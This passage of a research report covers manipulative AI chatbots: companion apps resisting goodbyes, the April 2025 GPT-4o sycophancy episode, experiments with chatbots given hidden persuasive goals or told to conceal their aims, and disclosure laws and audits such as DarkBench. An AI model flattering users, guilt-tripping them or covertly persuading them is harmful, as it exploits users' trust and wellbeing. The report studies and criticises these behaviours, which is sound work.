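The audit recorded the apps' messages but not how the apps came to produce them. De Freitas and colleagues sometimes describe the tactics as deliberate, but they list three possible origins: developers' instructions, optimisation and side effects of training. They also leave open whether designers know how common the tactics are.

The contrast with Flourish is the best evidence that design matters. Flourish is a public benefit corporation focused on mental health, and it was the only one of the six that didn't sell premium extras at the time. It gave no manipulative answers in 200, so its true rate is unlikely to be above about 1.5%. But Flourish may also differ from the others in its underlying model, its instructions and its users' requests, so the comparison cannot show that anybody at the other companies asked for clingy behaviour.

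When users create the characters, it is harder to tell why a character is manipulative. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and Character.ai advertises millions of user-made characters. A fictional boyfriend may grab the user's arm because an amateur author wrote him as possessive, or because the model was trained on many romances. If possessive characters hold people's attention, they become popular and appear more often on the front page. A company could therefore end up hosting many manipulative characters without writing any of them.

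Internal records could settle whether the behaviour was designed or emerged in training. An instruction to stop users leaving would prove that it was designed. If there was no such instruction and the AI's farewells became clingier with each round of training on engagement, that would suggest the behaviour emerged, as it did in the experiments with simulated approval. A company might also have noticed the behaviour and kept it because engagement figures were good.

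*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of proving intent by defining dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies "whether intentional or emergent". This definition suits outside auditors, who can establish that an app pressures people when they try to leave even if they can't establish whether anyone intended it.

### Sycophancy and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

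A chatbot can also keep people talking through sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that the facts don't warrant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for endorsing the user's actions, views and self-image. A chatbot can do this while contradicting the user, for example by telling somebody who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

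The best-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had not intended this, and its published guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy.

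The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made things worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

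Before the launch, tests on prepared questions generally had good results, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talked to it thought it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before a launch measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version.

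By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is OpenAI's own account, and the company called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It is still strong evidence that a well-resourced company can make a product more manipulative by accident. The A/B test worked, but it measured whether people liked the new version, and it could not detect flattery because many of them did. The effect was foreseeable, since OpenAI knew about the risk and had people whose impressions pointed towards it.

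Users cannot be relied on to notice or reject manipulation. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies in which one reply contained a dark pattern. Participants readily noticed tactics such as false claims of authority, but often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behaviour. Some preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting or convenient.

### Flattery, attachment and dependence

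Experiments since then have tested what sycophancy does to people. Cheng and colleagues first measured how common it was, using 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, 11 AI models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. This selection meant that a model could err only in the writer's favour, but the rate is too high to be explained by occasional random errors.

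In the team's second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot were afterwards more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by half a point. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that chose between the chatbots based on satisfaction and expected return visits would have chosen the one that left people less willing to repair their relationships.

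The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the other chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that always sides against them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral AI that set out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point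 scale), but they did not spend less time with other people.

The researchers think the damage comes from comparison, because friends who get tired or disagree seem less understanding than a chatbot that never does either. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly chose it because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, so offering users a choice of style would not solve the problem.

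#### Wanting more and liking it less

Emotional dependence is harder to measure, since people may talk to an AI every day and benefit from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern known from addiction research, in which people want something more while liking it less.

Researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in their relationship with the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

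At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet people became sadder about conversations ending over the weeks, and more so with the warm versions. Those who used the warm versions were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. Using a warm version for a month made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health.

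Liking fell while sadness at parting rose in 23% of participants. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, because it includes people who talked to the cold versions, and much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. A better estimate of warmth's effect is that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, as they usually are with a companion, it was one for every 11.

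These results are a problem for a company that relies on week-long tests. A warm chatbot appeals to people most at the start, so a short test will tend to overestimate how much they will like it later. The test will also end before much attachment has formed. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level of warmth.

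Evidence over longer periods is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively tended to continue, and those who continued reported slightly lower well-being, which was mainly linked to spending less time with others in person. The association is tiny, with early use one standard deviation higher going with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through this route. The survey also can't show which came first, since people whose friends have moved away, for example, may turn to a chatbot because they see fewer people.

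### When people stay because it helps

Defenders of engagement can point out that people usually come back to things they value. Novelists aren't expected to prove that readers benefited from staying up late with their books, and an AI companion can't comfort people who abandon it after a day. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the largest group, 45% of participants, came to like their AI more and to miss it more, as people do when a good friendship develops. It would be insulting to them to treat every extra minute of use as a sign of a problem.

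Experimental evidence supports this view. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The benefit recurred over a week of use, and participants had underestimated it. Feeling heard seemed to matter most, more than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation. De Freitas also led the farewell study, and the two sets of results are compatible because an app can comfort people for 20 minutes and then manipulate them when they try to leave.

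*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a study in which 3% of Replika users reported that the AI companion had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Self-reports can't establish what would have happened otherwise, but the benefit would be large even if only a small fraction of them were right.

The relief may not last. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 new university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. Only those who texted a person were less lonely at the end, and the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the diary did.

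The two findings may not conflict. De Freitas and his co-authors measured loneliness before and after people talked to the companion, while the Canadian researchers measured the change over a fortnight. A companion could make someone feel better every evening and still leave them just as lonely at the end of term. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that mood improved more during conversations with warm versions, but with no lasting gain in emotional health. Temporary relief is still worth having, particularly for people with nobody to text, though less so if it replaces an effort to meet someone.

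The case for engagement is therefore strongest when people return by choice and feel better for it, and much weaker in the minutes after they say goodbye, when most of those who reply are repeating that they want to leave. A company that counts both kinds of time together can't tell how much of its growth comes from each.

Engagement figures also don't show what the conversations lead to. In interviews reported in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), most of the young adults in romantic relationships with an AI thought the relationship was good for them. One woman said her companion nudged her to do the right thing and that she now took her medication far more reliably. Another participant's companion helped him manage stress by suggesting things like physical activity, and he stopped both his medication and his therapy. That may have been the right decision for him, but his engagement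 figures would look the same if it was dangerous.

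## Disclosure rules and whether disclosure protects people

Lawmakers have mostly responded to persuasive chatbots by requiring companies to tell people about them. Disclosure costs little, doesn't require companies to change the product, and lets users decide whether to keep talking. But companies can disclose several different things, and most of the new laws focus on telling users that they are talking to an AI, which they usually know already.

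### Five things an organisation can disclose

An organisation could disclose that the speaker is a machine, that somebody pays for the advice, which goal it scores the system on, which personal data shape the message, or which technique the message uses. The table gives an example of each from the pharmacy and shows which disclosures four recent laws require: Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 243, New York's law on AI companions, and Utah's law on mental health chatbots.

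| Disclosure | What the pharmacy could tell a patient | Which of the four laws require it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | "You are chatting with an automated assistant." | All four, with exceptions |
| Payment | "The maker of your tablets pays for this service." | Utah's, when a mental health chatbot advertises something |
| Goal | "We judge this assistant by how many patients renew." | None |
| Personal data | "We mention walking because you told us it was your goal." | None |
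| Technique | "This wording makes people feel guilty, and more of them renew." | None, though the EU requires notice of emotion recognition |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Cobalt notes that an amending regulation in July postponed some of the Act's other deadlines, but not this one. Providers must design chatbots so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty covers only genuine two-way exchanges, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

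The refill assistant answers patients who reply, so its exchanges are two-way. The pharmacy may have to comply as a provider, even though it bought the language model from another firm. Under European Commission guidelines (2026), a company becomes a provider if it modifies a system it bought, for instance by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name.

A reminder that the patient never answers, however, probably doesn't need a visible AI label. Providers must mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can read (systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026), but a patient can't see that mark. Deployers have to label text visibly only if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest, which hardly describes a private text message about tablets. Even published text of this kind needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody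 takes editorial responsibility.

Of the rules in Article 50, the one on emotion recognition comes closest to requiring organisations to disclose their techniques. Deployers must tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating, but they don't have to explain its purpose. The Act's definition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it excludes a companion app that infers from typed messages that somebody is lonely.

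The American laws are narrower. New York's, in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. California's, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human, but operators must also give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. Both laws exclude ordinary customer-service chatbots, so they probably would not cover the refill assistant.

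Since May 2025, Utah law has required a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before a person first uses it, again if the person returns after more than seven days, and whenever the person asks. If the chatbot advertises a product, it must identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship or business tie behind it. The law also goes beyond disclosure by banning companies from using what people type to choose or tailor advertisements for other products.

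None of the four laws requires a company to reveal the metric it optimises. A companion app in New York can remind a user every three hours that she is talking to a machine without telling her that the company trains it to keep her talking.

The EU's rules on political advertising don't govern chatbots, but they may offer a better model. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) points out that under these rules advertisers must name the sponsor and, if they used personal data for targeting, explain the main criteria.

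### Labels that people notice and ignore

Disclosure protects people only if they notice it, understand what it means for them, resist the influence where they should, and make better choices as a result.

People can notice an AI label and still be persuaded about as much as those who never see one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, while another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. Afterwards, 97.8% of the second group remembered the label. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 points with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small effect of the label.

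The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, at least 98% said they had been talking to one, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one.

That explanation doesn't work for written messages, where the author is less obvious. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an argument, written by GPT-4o, for a policy. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others it was a human policy expert, and gave the rest no information. Only 31% of the last group thought AI had written the argument, so the AI label was new information for most people, and nearly everyone who saw it believed it. Even so, the messages changed people's views almost equally with the AI label and with no label.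 The difference was 0.1 points, with a confidence interval of about two points either way.

This is not very surprising, because both experiments used messages full of evidence, and an argument doesn't get worse because a machine wrote it. A label might matter more when the influence depends on believing that a person wrote the message. For example, a patient may feel guilty about disappointing her pharmacist, and stop feeling guilty once she learns that no pharmacist wrote the message. But the experiments on companion apps' farewells give reason to doubt this, since some participants politely tried to spare the companion's feelings even though it had been introduced to them as an AI.

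### Telling people what the system is trying to do

Telling people the chatbot's purpose has more effect than the label alone. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They were more aware that somebody had tried to persuade them and silently argued back more, but they were not noticeably angrier. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning the purpose from that of learning that the chatbot had been told to hide it, which would make most people suspicious.

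A much vaguer warning can also reduce persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants before a conversation that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in people's political views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37 to 60). They did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole.

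In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This made no significant difference, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. If the finding holds up, it is useful for organisations that don't know exactly what their systems are doing, because they could still give a general warning.

### Sponsored books

Most companies use persuasive AI for purposes closer to shopping than to politics, and the results for shopping are less encouraging. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly picked a random fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

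Participants used a search engine or one of four versions of a chatbot, which ran on five leading models. Afterwards they said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in detecting promotion |
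|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Changing from a search engine to a chatbot made no significant difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuasive version reported any bias. Those who noticed bias were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted, so the problem was that most people did not suspect any.

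Labels and a warning roughly doubled detection but reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 percentage points, a statistically insignificant change. Judging from the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of one. Persuasion had raised sponsored choices 34 points above the neutral chatbot's rate, so halving that effect, as happened in the political experiments, would have meant a fall of about 17 points. The comparison between the labelled and unlabelled versions is imperfect because the researchers tested the labelled one about two weeks later.

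The weak effect may be partly because the labels were on the sponsored books, while much of the persuasion was in how the chatbots described the others. They described those books flatly or hedged with caveats, and of all the tactics Salvi and colleagues identified, these two were most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. A "Sponsored" label on one book doesn't warn a shopper that the chatbot is talking down the other four. Some chatbots also explained the label away by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

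Shoppers are also in a different position from voters. A voter who distrusts an argument about housing can keep her old opinion, but someone shopping for a book has to pick one, and may have only the chatbot's information to go on.

Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. When the researchers explained the whole experiment and offered the choice again, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. The drop was as large among people who had seen labels all along, so they seem to have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

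#### What carries over when nobody ordered the persuasion

The chatbots in this experiment persuaded people because they were instructed to, so the 61.2% figure doesn't predict what a shop would get from a chatbot that it had only rewarded for sales. The company in the experiment also knew exactly which books to label, but a company whose chatbot has learned by itself to favour certain products has no list of them.

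The failure to notice is more likely to carry over, because it depends on what people read and not on why the chatbot wrote it. Nobody told the models to describe other books unenthusiastically, either. They arrived at that tactic from their goal, much as the chatbots with a hidden objective did in the trial by Sabour and colleagues. A model trained on sales could find the same tactic. Because a dull description of a book is not a lie, a reviewer who read the model's messages one at a time would see nothing wrong with them.

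Hiding the persuasion reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 40.7%. This is mildly reassuring, because there is then no obvious reason why learning only from sales would make a system's persuasion subtler, unless customers who notice the persuasion stop buying.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People often call for disclosure because they think hidden influence is especially powerful. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this idea with 3,160 registered voters, who first used a general-purpose assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

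The hidden campaign moved attitudes towards basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a simple measure of support for the policy, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, usually in passing, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject.

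A pharmacy's chatbot doesn't have this difficulty, because every conversation is about renewing. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. A version instructed to present social media favourably moved their attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion is probably a greater risk in a chatbot with one job than in a general assistant.

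Users of the covert assistant were slightly more likely than others to say that their assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, but they trusted it as much and used it as often. All participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. The researchers did not compare people with and without a warning, so the study can't show what a warning would have added. It does show that recognising persuasion is not enough to stop it, because participants rated the open conversation as far more persuasive in intent than a neutral chat, and it still changed their views.

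### Marking the tactics as they happen

The fifth kind of disclosure names the technique. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does this during a conversation. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering people who asked about money towards risky decisions.

About half of the participants used the DISARM interface. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. People who clicked on a reply could see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, its aim and how it might be affecting them.

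Without the interface, participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 in the direction the chatbot was pushing. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. This is the largest protective effect in any of these experiments, but Smith and colleagues tested the notice, the tags and the explanations only together, so a general warning alone might have produced much of the effect.

Participants mostly resisted without saying so. About 40% of the messages they wrote with DISARM showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Participants' opinion of the chatbot's ethics fell further than their willingness to act on its advice. Some people may therefore think an adviser is dishonest and still follow its advice. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research on conflicts of interest in which disclosure made people feel more pressure to comply with advice they distrusted.

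### Whether people choose better

Helping people resist influence protects them only if the influence is harmful. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the disclosure halved the persuasive effect of a chatbot that had instructions to use facts and evidence.

A warning that weakens a pharmacy chatbot's influence on everybody could stop some patients from renewing prescriptions they need. Suppose that 100 patients have stopped renewing, and that 80 of them should start again while 20 have good reasons not to. The chatbot persuades half of each group, which produces 40 suitable renewals and ten unsuitable ones. If a warning halves its influence on both groups, it prevents five unsuitable renewals but also 20 suitable ones. A good disclosure would have to make patients discount a guilt appeal while still heeding useful facts, such as that their tablets run out on Friday.

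No experiment described here shows that disclosure can be this selective. DISARM came closest, because it marked particular phrases, but its chatbot always had a harmful aim, so participants had no good advice to disregard. In the bookshop experiment, the sponsored books were chosen at random and were on average no worse than the rest, so labels could do little to improve anyone's choice. Orchinik and Rand say that future research should examine how warnings affect persuasion that benefits people.

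### Consent and accountability

Defenders of disclosure can reply that patients have a right to know who is advising them and why, even if knowing doesn't change what they do. They can also argue that someone who knowingly chooses a sponsored book has accepted the sponsorship, which shoppers who don't know about it cannot do. Gallegos and colleagues found that their labels had no effect on persuasion, but note that labels may serve other purposes, such as helping people make informed decisions about what they read.

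This reply is partly right, but consent requires people to take the information in. Even with labels and a warning, participants in the bookshop experiment had an average detection accuracy of 35.1%. A notice does little for people's consent if they see it but don't connect it with the advice they are given. Consent also doesn't settle every case, because labelling a guilt appeal doesn't stop it from exploiting a patient's fear of being a burden.

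The accountability argument for disclosure is stronger, because it doesn't depend on every user paying attention. If the pharmacy has to publish the metric behind the refill assistant, a journalist, a patients' group or a regulator can ask why it measures renewals rather than health. Disclosure may also make the public less tolerant. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, but the plain AI label had no such effect. A company that expects this reaction has a reason to change its methods before it has to disclose them.

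Companies may treat disclosure as permission and tell customers who complain that they were warned. The European Commission's guidelines partly rule out that defence, at least under the AI Act. They state that complying with Article 50 does not make the use of a system lawful, and a system that gives every required notice can still fall under the Act's prohibitions.

### Manipulation that the organisation has not noticed

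In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew what there was to disclose because they had written the chatbot's instructions or chosen the sponsored books. An organisation that manipulates people unintentionally may have no such instructions or choices to disclose.

If a law required the pharmacy to quote the refill assistant's instructions, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with their chatbot, patients would read that the assistant is supposed to be friendly and accurate. The disclosure would be true, but it would reassure patients about a system that has learned to make them feel guilty. A duty to disclose techniques would not help either, because the product team has only noticed the assistant sending helpful reminders and would sincerely report that.

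Software can't yet reliably identify persuasive tactics from text. DISARM's tags were accurate because they came from the chatbot's own plan, where it chose a tactic before writing each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task agreed with them hardly better than chance, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11. An interface this inaccurate would miss some guilt appeals, and patients might assume that untagged messages were fair.

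The other four kinds of disclosure are easier because they concern how the organisation set the system up. The pharmacy knows the assistant is a machine, who pays for it, what records it can read and which metric the team tracks. It may not know which of those records shaped a particular message, since a trained model can respond to patterns nobody chose. But it can list the records the model has access to.

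The assistant's goal is probably the most useful of these to disclose, although none of the four laws requires it. The pharmacy can truthfully say "We judge this assistant by how many patients renew" even if nobody has noticed the guilt appeals, and patients would then know to expect pressure to renew. The pharmacy could add advice, such as "If you're not sure you still need these tablets, ask a pharmacist before you renew."

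No study described here has tested a statement like that. It is more specific than Orchinik and Rand's general warning and much less alarming than an order to conceal an aim, so its effect might be smaller than the effects in both experiments. The effect might also wear off, because a patient on long-term treatment would see the same two sentences every month, and people tend to stop reading repeated warnings.

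## Testing for unintended manipulation and designing against it

The pharmacy can look for unnoticed manipulation by checking what the refill assistant writes or by finding out what happens to the patients who read it. Checking the writing is cheap and can start before launch. Following patients takes months, but it is the only way to learn whether the messages led them to do things that were bad for them.

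### Tests of what the system writes

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Google with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of deceptive pattern. Each model answered every prompt once, and three of the models also judged all the answers.

| Pattern | What the judges looked for | Average rate | Range across models |
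|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% | 52% to 94% |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% | 41% to 97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation or criminal advice | 55% | 15% to 86% |
| Anthropomorphism | Posing as a person | 35% | 1% to 76% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 1% to 64% |
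| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's beliefs | 13% | 1% to 32% |

The overall rate was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The prompts were meant to provoke the behaviour, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these are not rates for everyday use. The overall figure also includes harmful behaviour that doesn't manipulate the user, such as helping them write misinformation.

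The benchmark is more useful for comparing models. Those from the same developer had similar rates, which suggests that a company's training methods matter. Kran and colleagues also conclude that some models are explicitly designed to favour their developers' products, but the rates can't show that, since a model could pick up the same bias from its training data without anyone intending it.

A pharmacy could use such a comparison to choose a provider, but the pharmacy's own instructions and retraining may change how the model behaves. The benchmark also leaves out nagging and "confirmshaming" (wording that makes people feel bad about saying no), both of which a refill assistant is especially likely to learn.

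A longer list can help reviewers notice such things. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, lists 37 deceptive patterns in five areas: exploiting data and memory, misleading people, prolonging use, creating a false emotional connection, and pressing people to spend money. The researchers drew them from earlier research on websites, games and other products, and included those that could also occur in chatbots, whether or not a designer intended them. For example, when the researchers told Meta's chatbot that they had a secret, it promised not to "tell a soul", although staff at chatbot companies may read conversations.

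The list includes examples but no rates, and some of its patterns, such as making users pay to avoid losing a companion's memories, are ones the researchers had not yet seen in chatbots. Finding a match doesn't prove manipulation. Joshi and colleagues describe a pattern called "safety blackmail", in which a service uses a stressful moment to extract more data. Their example is ChatGPT offering to help interpret a user's lab report, even though it advised the user to leave out their name. A refill assistant should ask a worried patient about side effects, even though this would look much like the same pattern.

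### Tests of what happens to people

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested both what a model writes and how it affects people. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model than those in DarkBench. The conversations were about public policy, investments or health. In the health experiments, people chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. Afterwards they could give up some of their bonus for what they believed was a trial supply.

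The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group read information cards that favoured one side. The second talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as promoting one of the supplements, and instructions not to deceive. The third talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, where they appeared in 8.8% of replies from the model given just a goal and 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate. So a hidden goal was enough to produce some cues, but the extra cues made no significant difference to people's beliefs or actions. Both models changed people's views on policy by about the same amount, and more than the cards did.

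The results varied in the other two subjects. On investments, telling the model to manipulate people helped it strengthen views they already leaned towards, but didn't help it reverse those views or get people to risk more of their bonus. On health, the model given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. The model told to manipulate reversed preferences more often than either the cards or the model with only a goal.

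Individual cues did not reliably predict success. In policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or made them doubt their environment. No cue was significantly associated with what people did. The model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting, in which case guilt didn't cause the failure. Testing this would require assigning the cues at random.

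The pharmacy's assistant may therefore influence patients a lot even if the pharmacy counts few guilt appeals. A large effect wouldn't show that the assistant manipulated them, because the experiments counted every change of mind, including those due to good arguments.

The pharmacy also can't rely entirely on a provider's tests and needs results from its own patients. Results differed between subjects and between countries, especially between India and the other two. Cue rates were higher in simulated conversations than in those with real people.

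### A trial of the refill assistant

The pharmacy could randomly assign patients who are due to renew to one of three groups: no message, a fixed reminder written by a pharmacist, or the refill assistant. It would have to exclude patients for whom a missed renewal could quickly be dangerous, such as those on insulin, so the results would not cover them. Suppose the trial has these results for every 1,000 patients:

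| Result | No message | Pharmacist's reminder | Refill assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed | 600 | 700 | 730 |
| Renewed a medicine they should not be taking | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| Wanted to cancel after learning how the message was chosen | – | 20 | 41 |

#### An untreated comparison group

Without the other two groups, the pharmacy would see only that 73% of the assistant's patients renewed. The untreated group shows that 60% would have renewed anyway. The group with the fixed reminder shows that ten of the remaining 13 points don't require an AI. Only the last three points can come from what the assistant does beyond reminding people.

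By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, the pharmacy would need about 3,700 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that three-point difference. The comparison would show whether the assistant was being credited with renewals that would have happened anyway, but not how it produced any extra ones. It might have answered a patient's question clearly or appealed to the patient's guilt.

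#### Delayed welfare outcomes

Three months later, pharmacists could phone the patients who renewed and ask whether they are taking the tablets, whether they have side effects or trouble paying, and whether a doctor has told them to stop. Comparing only the percentage of renewals that were unsuitable, 3.0% with the fixed reminder and 4.9% with the assistant, could understate the problem. The assistant produced 30 more renewals overall than the reminder, and 15 more unsuitable ones. If it didn't put off anyone who would have renewed after the fixed reminder, half of the renewals it added were unsuitable.

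This step would catch harm that doesn't show up in the renewal figures. It would miss manipulation that leaves patients no worse off, such as the invented statistic that prevents a stroke, and harms that take longer than three months to appear. Strokes are too rare for a trial of this size to measure, so the pharmacy would have to measure a substitute such as blood pressure.

#### Results for susceptible subgroups

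Average results could still look fine if the assistant treats a small group of patients badly. The pharmacy could decide in advance to examine certain groups, such as people who live alone or who have stopped a medicine before. It could also have software search half of the data for groups with unusual results, then check whether those results recur in the other half. This check matters because, if the pharmacy tests 20 groups in which nothing is wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

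Even a fairly large trial may miss the people who matter. If 2% of patients are susceptible, half of a 3,700-patient group contains about 37 of them. Suppose again that guilt raises their renewal rate by 40 points and lowers everyone else's by five. The pharmacy could easily detect an effect on those 37 if it knew who they were. But if the assistant targets them through a rough clue, and three out of four of the people it targets are not susceptible, the average effect on the targeted group is only:

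0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 5 = 6.25 percentage points

Detecting this would take about 1,000 targeted patients per group, and the half-sample has only 148.

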